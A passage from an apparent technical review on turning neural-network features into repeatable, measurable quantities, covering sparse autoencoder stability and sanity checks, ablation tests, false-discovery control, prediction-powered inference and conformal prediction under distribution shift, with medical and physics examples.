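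A separate group rated real photographs for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan then generated new pairs in which grooming stayed the same, and participants named a second feature, a wide or heavy face. The two researchers deliberately left the naming to outsiders because researchers who study such pairs themselves may see their own ideas in them, as people do with inkblots.

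Judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked well-groomed or heavy-faced. Between the top and bottom quarters of the ratings, the detention rate differed by 5.5 percentage points for grooming and 7.0 for heaviness. These gaps are about a quarter and a third of the network's 20.4-point gap. They can't be added together, because some defendants have both features. The main findings also held in a further 19,009 cases that the researchers had left untouched until a journal accepted the paper.

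People can rate a photograph without the network, so the measurement now depends on the raters, who need to agree with each other. For traits that psychologists had already studied, such as dominance and attractiveness, Ludwig and Mullainathan report a Cronbach's $\alpha$ between 0.87 and 0.98. This statistic estimates how reliable the average of several ratings is, with 1 being perfect. A single rating is less reliable than the average. If five people rate each face, an $\alpha$ of 0.87 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.57 between any two of them.

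Ratings of grooming would need a similar check before they could serve as measurements. The written procedure would have to state how many people rate each face, what scale they use, and who they are, because raters from another country or generation might judge grooming differently. These choices are also assumptions, but they are short enough to write out on one page.

### When replacement costs little

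The wavelet model probably matched its network because the data were noisy and scarce. The network had about 13,000 parameters and only 2,936 recordings to learn from, whereas the linear model had 31 parameters. With so little data, a flexible model easily fits noise, and a simple one that uses the right features can do better. The dark-matter formula similarly benefited from a form that suited the problem, at least outside the training range.

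Mirai and the judges' network were harder to replace, perhaps because they combine many faint cues. Asymmetry captured most of Mirai's predictive power, but only with the help of learned features. Ludwig and Mullainathan could use their procedure to name a third and fourth feature, but each would need its own participants and raters, and later features will probably add less.

These examples are also skewed towards success, because researchers seldom publish failed distillations. Ha and colleagues say that, depending on the problem, a wavelet model may be less accurate than the network or too hard to interpret. A hospital should therefore expect to lose some accuracy by replacing a network until a test on its own patients shows otherwise.

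### Why different descriptions fit the same network

Part of the ambiguity is harmless. The messages of two graph networks can differ by a rotation, like the activations of separately trained image networks. For an attraction in three dimensions, Cranmer and colleagues extracted

$$\phi^e_1 \approx \frac{0.021\,m_2\,\Delta x - 0.077\,m_2\,\Delta y}{r^3},$$

which mixes the horizontal and vertical parts of the force. Another training run could mix them differently. When they trained a network that adds up energies on the same simulations, they obtained a formula for energy. Physicists can convert between such versions, so the choice doesn't affect the predictions.

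The search for a formula returns a list of candidates, from short and crude to long and accurate, and someone has to choose one. Cranmer and colleagues choose the formula with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added length. This works well for one force law in two dimensions, where the error falls from 2.48 to 0.47 at the correct formula and barely improves afterwards. For another force law, two candidates score 0.44 and 0.42, so a slightly different rule would change the choice. The shorter of the two leaves out one direction of the force and has nearly nine times the error of the longer one.

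Two formulas can also agree wherever there are data and differ elsewhere. If a network were trained on pendulums released from up to 5 degrees, the school formula for the period and the more accurate one would fit it about equally well, since they differ by at most 0.05% in that range. We couldn't determine from the network which one to use at 20 degrees, where the difference matters.

With wavelets, the result depends on how strongly researchers weight each term of the expression they minimise. In the cell study, different weights produced very different patterns, although most still responded to sudden changes. In a simulation where they knew the correct wavelet, Ha and colleagues recovered it from three different starting points, but they chose the weights by comparing the results with that wavelet. From one starting point only large values of one weight worked, and from another only small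 ones. In a real problem, researchers have to choose the weights by predictive accuracy, which can't distinguish between two patterns that predict equally well.

Verbal descriptions are even less precise. Two faces that differ in grooming may also differ in apparent wealth or health, and participants name whichever difference they have a word for. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that their two features don't appear to be simple stand-ins for wealth, mental health or drug use. The second feature also depends on the first, grooming, because they looked for it only after holding grooming constant.

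This ambiguity matters most to someone who wants to know what the network itself computes. Singh and colleagues distinguish a model's accuracy about the data from an interpretation's accuracy about the model, and a replacement can predict the data accurately while describing the network inaccurately. Scorzato needs only accuracy about the data, because his new model has to make predictions without help from the network. Rival formulas are even useful to him. If researchers test them on real data and keep the state-of-the-art ones, the spread of their predictions on a new case gives a first indication of how wrong the chosen formula could be.

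## Testing whether an extracted feature is repeatable and real

Extraction methods return a result whether or not there is anything to find. A sparse autoencoder fills its dictionary even if the network has random weights, and a search for formulas always ends with a formula. Before a hospital pays to measure an extracted feature, it should check whether the feature reappears when researchers repeat the extraction, whether the network uses it, and whether it corresponds to anything in the patients. These questions need separate tests. For example, the metal letter that marks the left or right side of an X-ray might produce a feature that reappears every time and strongly affects the network's answer, even though it has nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

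### Repeating the extraction

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Their main pair had 32,768 dictionary entries each and were trained on activations from one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order.

The order of the entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first matched entries across dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's directions and once on the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 entries on the larger model Llama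 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7, so the matches are not accidental. But 0.7 is a lenient standard for a measurement, since it allows matched directions to be up to 46 degrees apart.

Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Many unshared features had convincing descriptions, so a good description is weak evidence that a feature will reappear. One unshared feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicted when the feature would be active. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to something unrelated.

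Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each feature separately. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and calculated

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a match for feature } i}{95}.$$

The average was about 0.75, and most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. This looks better than Paulo and Belrose's result, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model, a smaller dictionary and a matching rule that ignored the encoder. Such differences make percentages from different studies hard to compare.

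The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words. Removing them also damaged GPT-2's predictions much less, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

As a group, however, the unstable features occupied roughly the same part of the activation space in every run. Each run seems to describe that space using different directions, much as the activations of separately trained networks can differ by a rotation. In such cases, researchers can report the space that the features span but shouldn't name the individual directions.

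Several methods improve agreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed duplicates and built a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights. The share of surviving features common to three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%, but the penalty eliminated most of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 features in one setting compared with 16,384 without it. The number of shared features therefore rose much less, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary would have given much of the same benefit.

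Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. In their theory, a small dictionary recovers the most common features in its training data, and larger dictionaries add rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with 4,000 entries had a match in dictionaries of all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. If the theory also holds for medical images, features for common findings will be easier to reproduce than those for rare diseases.

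Two matching features may still affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of the image network DINOv2, therefore recommends reporting both how many matched pairs point in similar directions and how many have the same effect on the output. All these studies repeat only the extraction. Measurement stability also requires agreement between retrained networks, so a hospital would have to retrain the network and repeat the extraction.

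### Comparing learned features with random ones

Some tests are so easy that a meaningless result passes them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example from physics. Researchers who simplify a complicated system often check whether the simplified description predicts its own future values. A description that reduces every state to zero predicts them perfectly, because they are always zero, and it passed the check on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

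Researchers have made similar mistakes with networks. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested methods for making saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's answer. Many of the methods produced nearly the same map after the team replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) recount in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. The maps tended to highlight edges, which people also notice, so they looked sensible whatever the network had learned.

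Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this idea to sparse autoencoders. They fixed some parts of an autoencoder at random values, trained the rest, and compared the result with a fully trained autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one version, every dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. Its features scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 after full training, and worked about as well or better for editing facts, such as changing the country the model assigns to Paris. Its reconstructions explained 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% after full training.

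These directions were only partly random, however. A similarity of 0.8 still lets training determine 36% of a direction's squared length, which is considerable freedom in a space of 2,304 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the explained variation fell to 58% and the editing score fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6, so full training evidently does capture something. But in a test of how well the single best feature identified a concept, the completely random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained ones. With 73,728 features to choose from, one will often match a concept by chance.

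They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The top-k design, which MacMillan and Ouellette used on GraphCast, recovered 43%.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general. A score is informative only if researchers also report the score of a random dictionary.

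### Removing a feature and rerunning the network

As with probes, a correlation doesn't show that the network uses a feature. Suppose two activations always have the same value, and the next layer uses only the second one. The first activation predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect on the output.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary in the data, the data cannot determine its effect. To a first approximation, the average effect is

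$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(h)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla F(h)\bigr],$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $\Delta(h)$ is the change that researchers make to it, and $\nabla F(h)$ shows how strongly the output $F$ responds to each activation. In the example, the output responds only to the second activation, so $\nabla F = (0, 1)$. Increasing the first activation by 1 means $\Delta = (1, 0)$, which gives an effect of 0. A regression of the output on the first activation would predict 1.

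They tested this on four language models by removing single features. The formula correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with only 17% to 35% for a linear probe fitted to the data. The probe did worse than guessing partly because it read only the last position in the text, so it predicted no change for features active only at earlier positions, which counted as an error. The probe also greatly exaggerated the size of effects. The formula's estimate was typically 3% to 5% of the probe's. The formula is reliable only for small changes, so researchers should confirm important results by rerunning the network.

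*Null Controls* shows how often a strong association leads to an effect. Its researchers chose 600 features from autoencoders trained on Pythia models. When one of these features was active, a particular word came next more than four times as often as usual. They then removed each feature and measured how much the model's prediction error $L$ increased where that word came next ($C$) and everywhere else:

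$$S = \frac{\Delta L_{C} - \Delta L_{\text{elsewhere}}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}.$$

A feature passed if $S$ exceeded 1.96 and the error on its associated word increased. Of the 405 features with enough data, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about equally active but associated with other words. Strong association is therefore useful but not conclusive evidence that a feature has the expected effect.

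Some features may have failed because the test missed real effects. The researchers also removed directions that should affect the chosen word, and in two of the four settings the test often missed the effect. In the other two, it detected the effect of 90% of these directions but supported only 40% of the features.

A network may also contain a physically meaningful feature without using it for its main task. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied PolarBERT, a network that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in the Antarctic ice. They divided a million simulated events into five separate sets to train the autoencoder, check its reconstructions, look for features, validate them and test interventions. They also trained four autoencoders with different random seeds.

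The team found features that tracked the brightness of an event, the quality of the detector signals and the geometry of the detector, but removing these features barely changed the predicted direction. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction shifted the predicted direction by only 0.65 degrees on average, compared with 56 degrees when the team replaced the activations with their average, so a poor autoencoder can't explain this result. The predicted direction depended mainly on a single axis with no simple physical name.

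Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second output stage on the same activations to predict the error in the direction. This stage did rely on the brightness and quality features. Researchers who claim that a network uses a feature therefore need to say which output depends on it.

### False hits among thousands of features

Suppose researchers test 20,000 features for a link with collapsed lungs, and no such link exists. If each test has a 1% chance of a false positive, about 200 features will still appear linked. A reader who sees only the most striking one can't tell that it was picked from 20,000.

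The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each feature must then pass at a level of one in two million, which keeps the chance of even one false hit below 1% but misses many weaker links. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false hits among the features that researchers report. They rank the features by p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no link. They then find the last rank $k$ at which

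$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

where $m$ is the number of tests and $q$ is the share of false hits they will tolerate, and accept every feature up to that rank. With 20,000 features and $q = 10\%$, the hundredth feature needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of correlated ones, but not for all.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a method that allows for correlated features. It gives each feature an artificial copy, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the answer. A model receives both and assigns them coefficients $\beta_j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$. The feature's score is

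$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|.$$

A useless feature is as likely to score below zero, meaning its copy did better, as above zero, so the number of large negative scores gives a rough estimate of how many large positive ones are due to chance. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features in a small language model for a link with the sentiment of film reviews. With a 10% limit on false discoveries, 129 passed.

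Some of the other three quarters of the features may be informative, because the method limits false discoveries but not missed ones. Enkhbayar's conclusion that they carry no relevant signal therefore doesn't follow. The limit on false discoveries also depends on making the copies from the right distribution, and Enkhbayar used a normal distribution even though sparse features are often exactly zero. The method tests only whether a feature is linked to the sentiment of a review, not whether the network uses it.

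Researchers can also produce false positives by checking their results repeatedly and stopping when the results look good. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, five evenly spaced checks raise the false-positive rate to about 14%. Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem, so researchers can stop whenever they like. Guo, Li and Chen cite two examples from 2026, Khera's test for validating autoencoder features and Asiaee's method for interventions that researchers choose as they go.

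One such test works like a series of bets. Suppose that removing an irrelevant feature is equally likely to raise or lower the network's error on each new case. Researchers start with 1 point and, on each case, bet half their points that the error will rise, gaining or losing the amount they bet. For an irrelevant feature, the chance of ever reaching 100 points is at most 1%, however long they continue. If the error rises every time, they reach 100 points after 12 cases. To test 20,000 features and keep the chance that any irrelevant one passes at or below 1%, they would need to require 2 million points for each feature, which takes at least 36 cases.

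### From the network to the phenomenon

Even a repeatable feature that strongly affects a model's output may not show how the phenomenon works. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), Oh and Jin argue that reliable predictions and a faithful explanation of the model don't establish that the phenomenon works as the explanation describes. They reason that the reliability check compares predictions with outcomes and the faithfulness check compares the explanation with the model. Neither check tests the mechanism behind the outcomes, so making both stricter doesn't help.

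The first of their three cases is a real study from 2021, in which DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on the left and right markers on the images, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The explanations correctly showed this reliance, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

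In the second case, patients' position in the X-ray goes together with the diagnosis in every population that researchers can test. A network that relies on position and one that relies on the lungs then make identical predictions on all the available data, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Researchers would need to find a ward that positions every patient the same way, or alter the images.

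The third case is a model that is always right. It is like a program that computes the sum of the numbers from 1 to $n$ as $n(n+1)/2$. The program always gives the same answer as someone who adds the numbers one by one, but an accurate description of how it works would not describe what that person does.

The premise that neither check examines the mechanism is correct if reliability means agreement with observed outcomes. It is less clearly correct if researchers also test predictions after intervening in the world, for instance by treating some patients, because the results then depend on causes. Oh and Jin count such tests as evidence from outside the model and its explanation, so the disagreement is partly about which tests count as outside evidence.

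Oh and Jin also argue that if a true belief and a false one have the same credentials, those credentials can't be what justifies the true one. This is right for two mechanisms that predict exactly the same outcomes, but the outcomes can still rule out mechanisms that predict different ones. Suppose ten mechanisms seem equally plausible, one of them is correct, and the outcomes rule out eight. The probability of the correct one rises from 10% to 50%, although the outcomes can't distinguish it from the other remaining mechanism. Reliability and faithfulness therefore can't establish a mechanism by themselves, but they may provide some evidence for one.

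### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest how a phenomenon might work, if other evidence makes the suggestion worth pursuing. Oh had already defended this use in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024). Critics such as Cynthia Rudin object that post-hoc explanations, which researchers produce after training a model, only approximate what the model does. Oh replies that scientists often learn from simplified models, as long as they know the models' limits and test what follows from them.

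Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreas tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Research on the disease has focused on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied more on other hormone-producing cells and on nerve tissue. Guided by such explanations, Klein and colleagues defined measurable quantities, such as the distance in micrometres between fat cells and the clusters of hormone-producing cells. They found that this distance was shorter in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

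This is close to what Scorzato proposes, because the distance has a unit and researchers can measure it without the classifier. But they have to outline the cells first, which Klein and colleagues found difficult. The result doesn't show that nearby fat cells cause harm; that hypothesis still needs an experiment. Oh also acknowledges relying on a single case study, which can't show how often such hypotheses are right.

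Scorzato's remedy doesn't require a mechanism. A simple model that used the patient's position could predict well wherever position and diagnosis remained linked. Its advantage over the network is that everyone could see it relies on this link, so a hospital that positions all its patients alike would know not to use it.

He also doesn't require that the network use the feature. The brightness of a neutrino event had almost no effect on PolarBERT's estimate of direction, but it helped predict the error. A feature that appeared in only one dictionary could also be valuable if people can measure it and it predicts outcomes in new patients. Tests of repeatability and use mainly help researchers decide which features are worth measuring.

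### What to report

The table matches each question with a test and the least that researchers should report about it.

| Question | Test | Minimum report |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature reappear? | Repeat the extraction with new random seeds, then with retrained networks | Number of runs, matching rule, and share of runs in which this feature had a match |
| Does the network use it? | Remove or change the feature and rerun the network | Effect on a named output, compared with random directions, equally active features and a direction known to matter |
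| Does it correspond to anything in the system studied? | Measure it without the network in new cases and, where possible, change it in an experiment | Measuring procedure, its precision, the result, and the rival explanations tested, such as hospital or machine |

Researchers should also state how many features, layers and settings they searched, how they corrected for the number of tests, and which data they used at each step. If they stopped collecting data early, they should give the rule they followed. They should report the features that failed too, because readers need them to judge how far chance could explain the successes.

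## From features to error estimates

Once a hospital has measurable features, it can build a simple model on them and ask how wrong the model's predictions will be. The prediction error has several components. The hospital can estimate some of them statistically from data, but estimates of the others depend on assumptions about future patients.

### Adding up the errors

Suppose a hospital predicts how many days a collapsed lung will take to re-expand. In this invented example, $x_1$ is the width of the air gap on the X-ray in centimetres, $x_2$ is a breathlessness score, and the model is

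$$y = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2.$$

Repeated measurements of the same patients show a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.1 in $x_1$ and 0.4 in $x_2$. Even with perfect measurements, real recovery times would differ from the model's predictions by about 0.3 days, because other things also affect recovery. This is the residual error. For now, we assume the coefficients are known.

The coefficient of 2 turns an error of 0.1 cm into 0.2 days, and the coefficient of 0.5 turns an error of 0.4 points into 0.2 days as well. Independent errors partly cancel, so we add their squares and take the root:

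$$\sqrt{(2 \times 0.1)^2 + (0.5 \times 0.4)^2 + 0.3^2} = \sqrt{0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09} \approx 0.41.$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of predictions will be within 0.8 days of the truth.

Now suppose the hospital uses a network to measure the air gap, and retrained versions of the network disagree with a spread of 0.3 cm. The first term grows from 0.04 to 0.36, and the total error from 0.41 to 0.70 days. Poor measurement stability now accounts for almost three quarters of the squared error, so the hospital should improve its measurement of the gap before it works on the breathlessness score. Averaging nine versions would bring the spread back to 0.1 cm if their errors were independent, but it would not remove an error that all the versions share.

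The sum also assumes that the errors in the two features are unrelated. They may be related if, for example, a doctor who has just seen a wide gap on the X-ray scores the patient as more breathless. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the sum under the root gains a term of $0.08\rho$. The total error then ranges from 0.30 days, when the two errors always move in opposite directions, to 0.50 days, when they always rise and fall together.

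Researchers can easily count measurement error twice, because they usually find the residual error by comparing outcomes with predictions that already use imperfect measurements. In this example, that comparison would give 0.41, not 0.3. The breakdown is still useful because it lets the hospital predict what will happen if it changes an instrument.

### Errors from fitting and choosing

The coefficients also have errors, because researchers fit them to a limited number of patients. Standard regression software reports these errors. If the coefficient of $x_1$ is uncertain by 0.1, a patient whose gap is 2 cm wider than average has an extra error of 0.2 days, which raises the total from 0.41 to 0.46. For an average patient, the extra error is close to zero. The stated error therefore grows with distance from the data, as it should, but it is correct only if the straight-line relationship still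 holds there.

Noisy measurements cause a different problem, one that adding more patients won't solve. Suppose the true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.6 cm across patients and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 cm. Then a fifth of the variance in the readings is noise, and the fitted coefficient will tend towards 1.6 instead of 2. Because 1.6 is the best multiplier for readings this noisy, it does no harm while the hospital keeps the same instrument, but it will be too low when the hospital buys a more precise one.

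The choice of features introduces another bias. If researchers use data on 100 patients to search 20,000 features that are unrelated to recovery, the best one will typically have a correlation of about 0.4 with recovery time. In new patients, that correlation will average zero. Standard formulas for the error of a coefficient don't account for this search, so they make the chosen feature's relationship with recovery time look far more certain than it is.

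The usual remedy is to split the data. Researchers find their features in the first part, fit the coefficients in the second and measure the prediction error in the third, which they use only once. Dell and Rambachan argue that if researchers don't use the held-out data in their search, it doesn't matter how they came up with the feature, whether from an expert's hunch or a language model's suggestion. They cite a 2026 study in which Obermeyer and colleagues gradually altered electrocardiograms to see what a predictor responded to, and found a new feature of the waveform that predicts sudden cardiac death.

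When features are extracted from a network, the network's training data belong in the first part, because those patients' outcomes have already shaped the features. All images of one patient must also go into the same part. Splitting leaves less data for fitting, and halving that data makes the coefficient errors about 40% larger. Cross-validation wastes less data, but researchers then have to repeat the search for features in every round.

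### Correcting machine readings

Measuring a feature by hand for every patient may be too expensive. Prediction-powered inference, which Dell and Rambachan trace to older work on missing data, combines many machine readings with a small set of trusted measurements. A network reads all $N$ cases, and experts measure a random sample of $n$ of them. If $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the machine's reading of case $i$ and $M_i$ the trusted measurement, the estimated average is

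$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{\mu}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}}\bigl(M_i - \hat{\mu}_i\bigr).$$

The first term is the average machine reading and the second corrects its average error.

Suppose a hospital uses a network to measure the gap in 10,000 X-rays, and the average is 2.4 cm. Radiologists measure 200 of the same X-rays by hand, and their measurements are on average 0.3 cm smaller than the network's, so the corrected average is 2.1 cm. If true gaps vary by 0.6 cm and the network's errors by 0.15 cm, the corrected average is uncertain by about 0.012 cm, compared with 0.042 cm for the 200 hand measurements alone. The hospital would need about 2,400 hand measurements to get the same precision without the network. If the network's errors varied by 0.9 cm instead, the uncertainty would be about 0.06 cm, and the hospital would do better to use the hand measurements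 alone. The corrected average would still be valid, because larger network errors make it less precise without biasing it.

This complicates Scorzato's view that a network's weights belong among the assumptions. The corrected average is valid whatever the weights are, because its validity depends on the random sample and not on how the network works. The same correction works for regression coefficients. But it doesn't improve individual readings, so a doctor with one new patient still faces the network's full error.

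The method also needs the trusted measurements to be reliable, and every case must have a known chance of being selected for measurement. If radiologists measured only X-rays with an obvious gap, the correction could be wrong for all the others. Dell and Rambachan say a couple of hundred careful labels are often enough for a yes-or-no question when the machine is reasonably accurate.

A hospital without its own trusted sample has to use one from another hospital, and its estimate then depends on what it assumes is the same at both. Suppose half the patients at the first hospital had a collapsed lung, and a network flagged 90% of them and 10% of the others. At the second hospital, it flags 26% of patients. If the network's error rates are the same at both hospitals, 20% of patients at the second have a collapsed lung. If instead 90% of flagged patients and 10% of unflagged ones have the condition,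 as at the first hospital, the answer is 31%. Dell and Rambachan find the first assumption more plausible when the condition physically produces the signal, as burning crops produce the smoke that a satellite detects. This also applies to a collapsed lung on an X-ray, provided the two hospitals use similar machines.

### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

Other methods keep the whole network and estimate its error from the outside. Besides ensembles of separately trained networks, researchers use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times and switches off random units each time. Both methods produce a set of probabilities $Q_1(x), \dots, Q_T(x)$ for the same input, and users take the mean as the prediction and the spread as its uncertainty:

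$$\bar{Q}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} Q_t(x), \qquad u(x)^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(Q_t(x) - \bar{Q}(x)\bigr)^2.$$

Grefsrud and colleagues treat these methods as approximations to the Bayesian average over all plausible networks. They use a simple case to explain what such an average should give where data are scarce. If $s$ of $N$ observed cases belong to class 1, and the prior is worth $a$ imaginary cases of each class, the estimated probability of class 1 is

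$$\frac{s + a}{N + 2a}.$$

With $a = 1$, the estimate is 1/2 before any observations and 2/3 after one case of class 1. With $a = 0$, that single case gives a probability of 1 with no uncertainty. Only $a = 0$ is unbiased on average, so no method can be perfectly unbiased and also give cautious estimates where it has little data. Far from their training data, the ReLU networks behaved as if $a$ were zero, although Grefsrud and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison.

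They also tried many training settings. Most of the networks with higher uncertainty estimates on distant inputs had learned badly and did worse on familiar data. Replacing ReLU with a function whose output has an upper limit helped only sometimes.

In a further test, the two classes were statistically identical, so the correct probability was 50% everywhere. The ensemble's predictions far from the data varied greatly with the training settings. Another type of network, designed to estimate its own uncertainty, gave about 50% but with almost no uncertainty. The Gaussian process had done well in the main test, but here its estimated uncertainty fell to near zero everywhere as the training data grew. Ensembles may still be useful for ranking familiar cases by difficulty, but a hospital can't rely on them to flag unfamiliar patients.

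### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee without a prior or any assumption about how the model works. For a numerical prediction, researchers take $n$ labelled cases that the model has not seen and record the size of its error on each. They sort these errors and find the one at rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of misses they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. The prediction for a new case, plus or minus that error, is the interval. With 99 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, they use the 90th smallest error. If the new case is drawn like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90.

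For classification, the method gives a set of possible answers instead of an interval. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, state the guarantee for such a set $\hat{C}$ as

$$P\bigl\{Y_{n+1} \in \hat{C}(X_{n+1})\bigr\} \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

It requires exchangeability, which means that the labelled cases and the new one would be equally probable in any order. It works with any model, including the two-feature model for collapsed lungs, but the intervals are wide if the model is bad.

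The guarantee applies to average coverage. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 95% of healthy patients and 45% of sick ones. If one patient in ten is sick, the average is 90%. At a hospital where half the patients are sick, it falls to 70%, even though the network works as well as before on each group. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates this failure by resampling test images to change the class frequencies. It recommends reweighting the labelled cases if the hospital knows the new frequencies beforehand, for example from past patient records.

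### Coverage after a shift

The loss of coverage from a distribution shift is hard to predict, as Lee (2026) found in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*. Lee trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020, set their conformal thresholds on records from the following months, and tested them on records from after July 2020. Although all eight tasks went through the same pandemic and had the same coverage target of 90%, coverage stayed at 99.9% in one task and fell to 12.4% in another. Standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in every task, but their results were almost unrelated to how much coverage was lost.

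How much a model relied on its most important feature was a better predictor. This share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage across the eight tasks, and 0.85 when Lee added eight tasks from other fields. Lee's models were boosted decision trees, which add up many small sets of yes-or-no rules. For neural networks, the correlation was only 0.43, too weak to distinguish from chance with eight tasks.

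The result points to a risk in Scorzato's remedy, since a model with few features has to rely heavily on each of them. But when the features are named, anyone who reads the list can easily foresee some failures. In two of the three worst tasks, for example, the main feature was the sales document number, and almost none of those numbers appeared again in later records.

Methods exist for restoring coverage, at a price. One adjusts the threshold as outcomes come in. It recovered much of the coverage in Lee's worst tasks, but in one of them the sets then contained between 74% and 89% of the 459 possible answers, which is hardly a prediction. Another method gives each labelled case a weight,

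$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

so that cases resembling the new population count for more. The guarantee then holds again if researchers know these weights exactly and the relationship between inputs and outcomes has not changed. In practice they have to estimate the weights. If five of 100 labelled cases receive nearly all the weight, the interval in effect depends on five patients.

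Laghuvarapu and colleagues limit how large the weights can become, and report that this reduced coverage errors in predicting molecular properties by more than half compared with existing methods. Another version of their method makes no prediction where the labelled data give too little support. Its coverage applies only to the cases it predicts, so a hospital would need another plan for the rest.

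Shifts can also make intervals too wide. In a small simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), the new cases were easier to predict than the old ones, and coverage rose from 90% to 94.6%. The intervals extended 2.51 units to each side when 2.13 would have been enough. Needlessly wide intervals might lead a doctor to order unnecessary tests.

### Mapping a network against measurable properties

Measurable quantities can help even when scientists keep the network. For example, astronomers used two networks, each with over 12 million parameters, to search images from the Dark Energy Survey for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose mass bends the light of more distant galaxies into arcs or rings. They found about 500 good candidates but didn't know which kinds of lenses the networks had missed.

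Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding*, studied this by sorting test images according to a known property, such as brightness. For each group of a few hundred images, they averaged the score that the network gave to the correct answer:

$$\langle s_p \rangle = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i,$$

where $p$ is the value of the property and $N$ the number of images in the group. For properties without a recorded value, they altered the images themselves, for instance by adding noise.

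The size of the ring barely affected either network, but brightness mattered more. Both networks became less reliable when the distant galaxy was fainter than about magnitude 21.5 (larger magnitudes mean fainter objects), and one also did badly when the nearer galaxy was brighter than magnitude 19. When Jacobs and colleagues randomly rescaled the colours by about 50%, accuracy on a balanced set of images fell from nearly 100% to about 75%.

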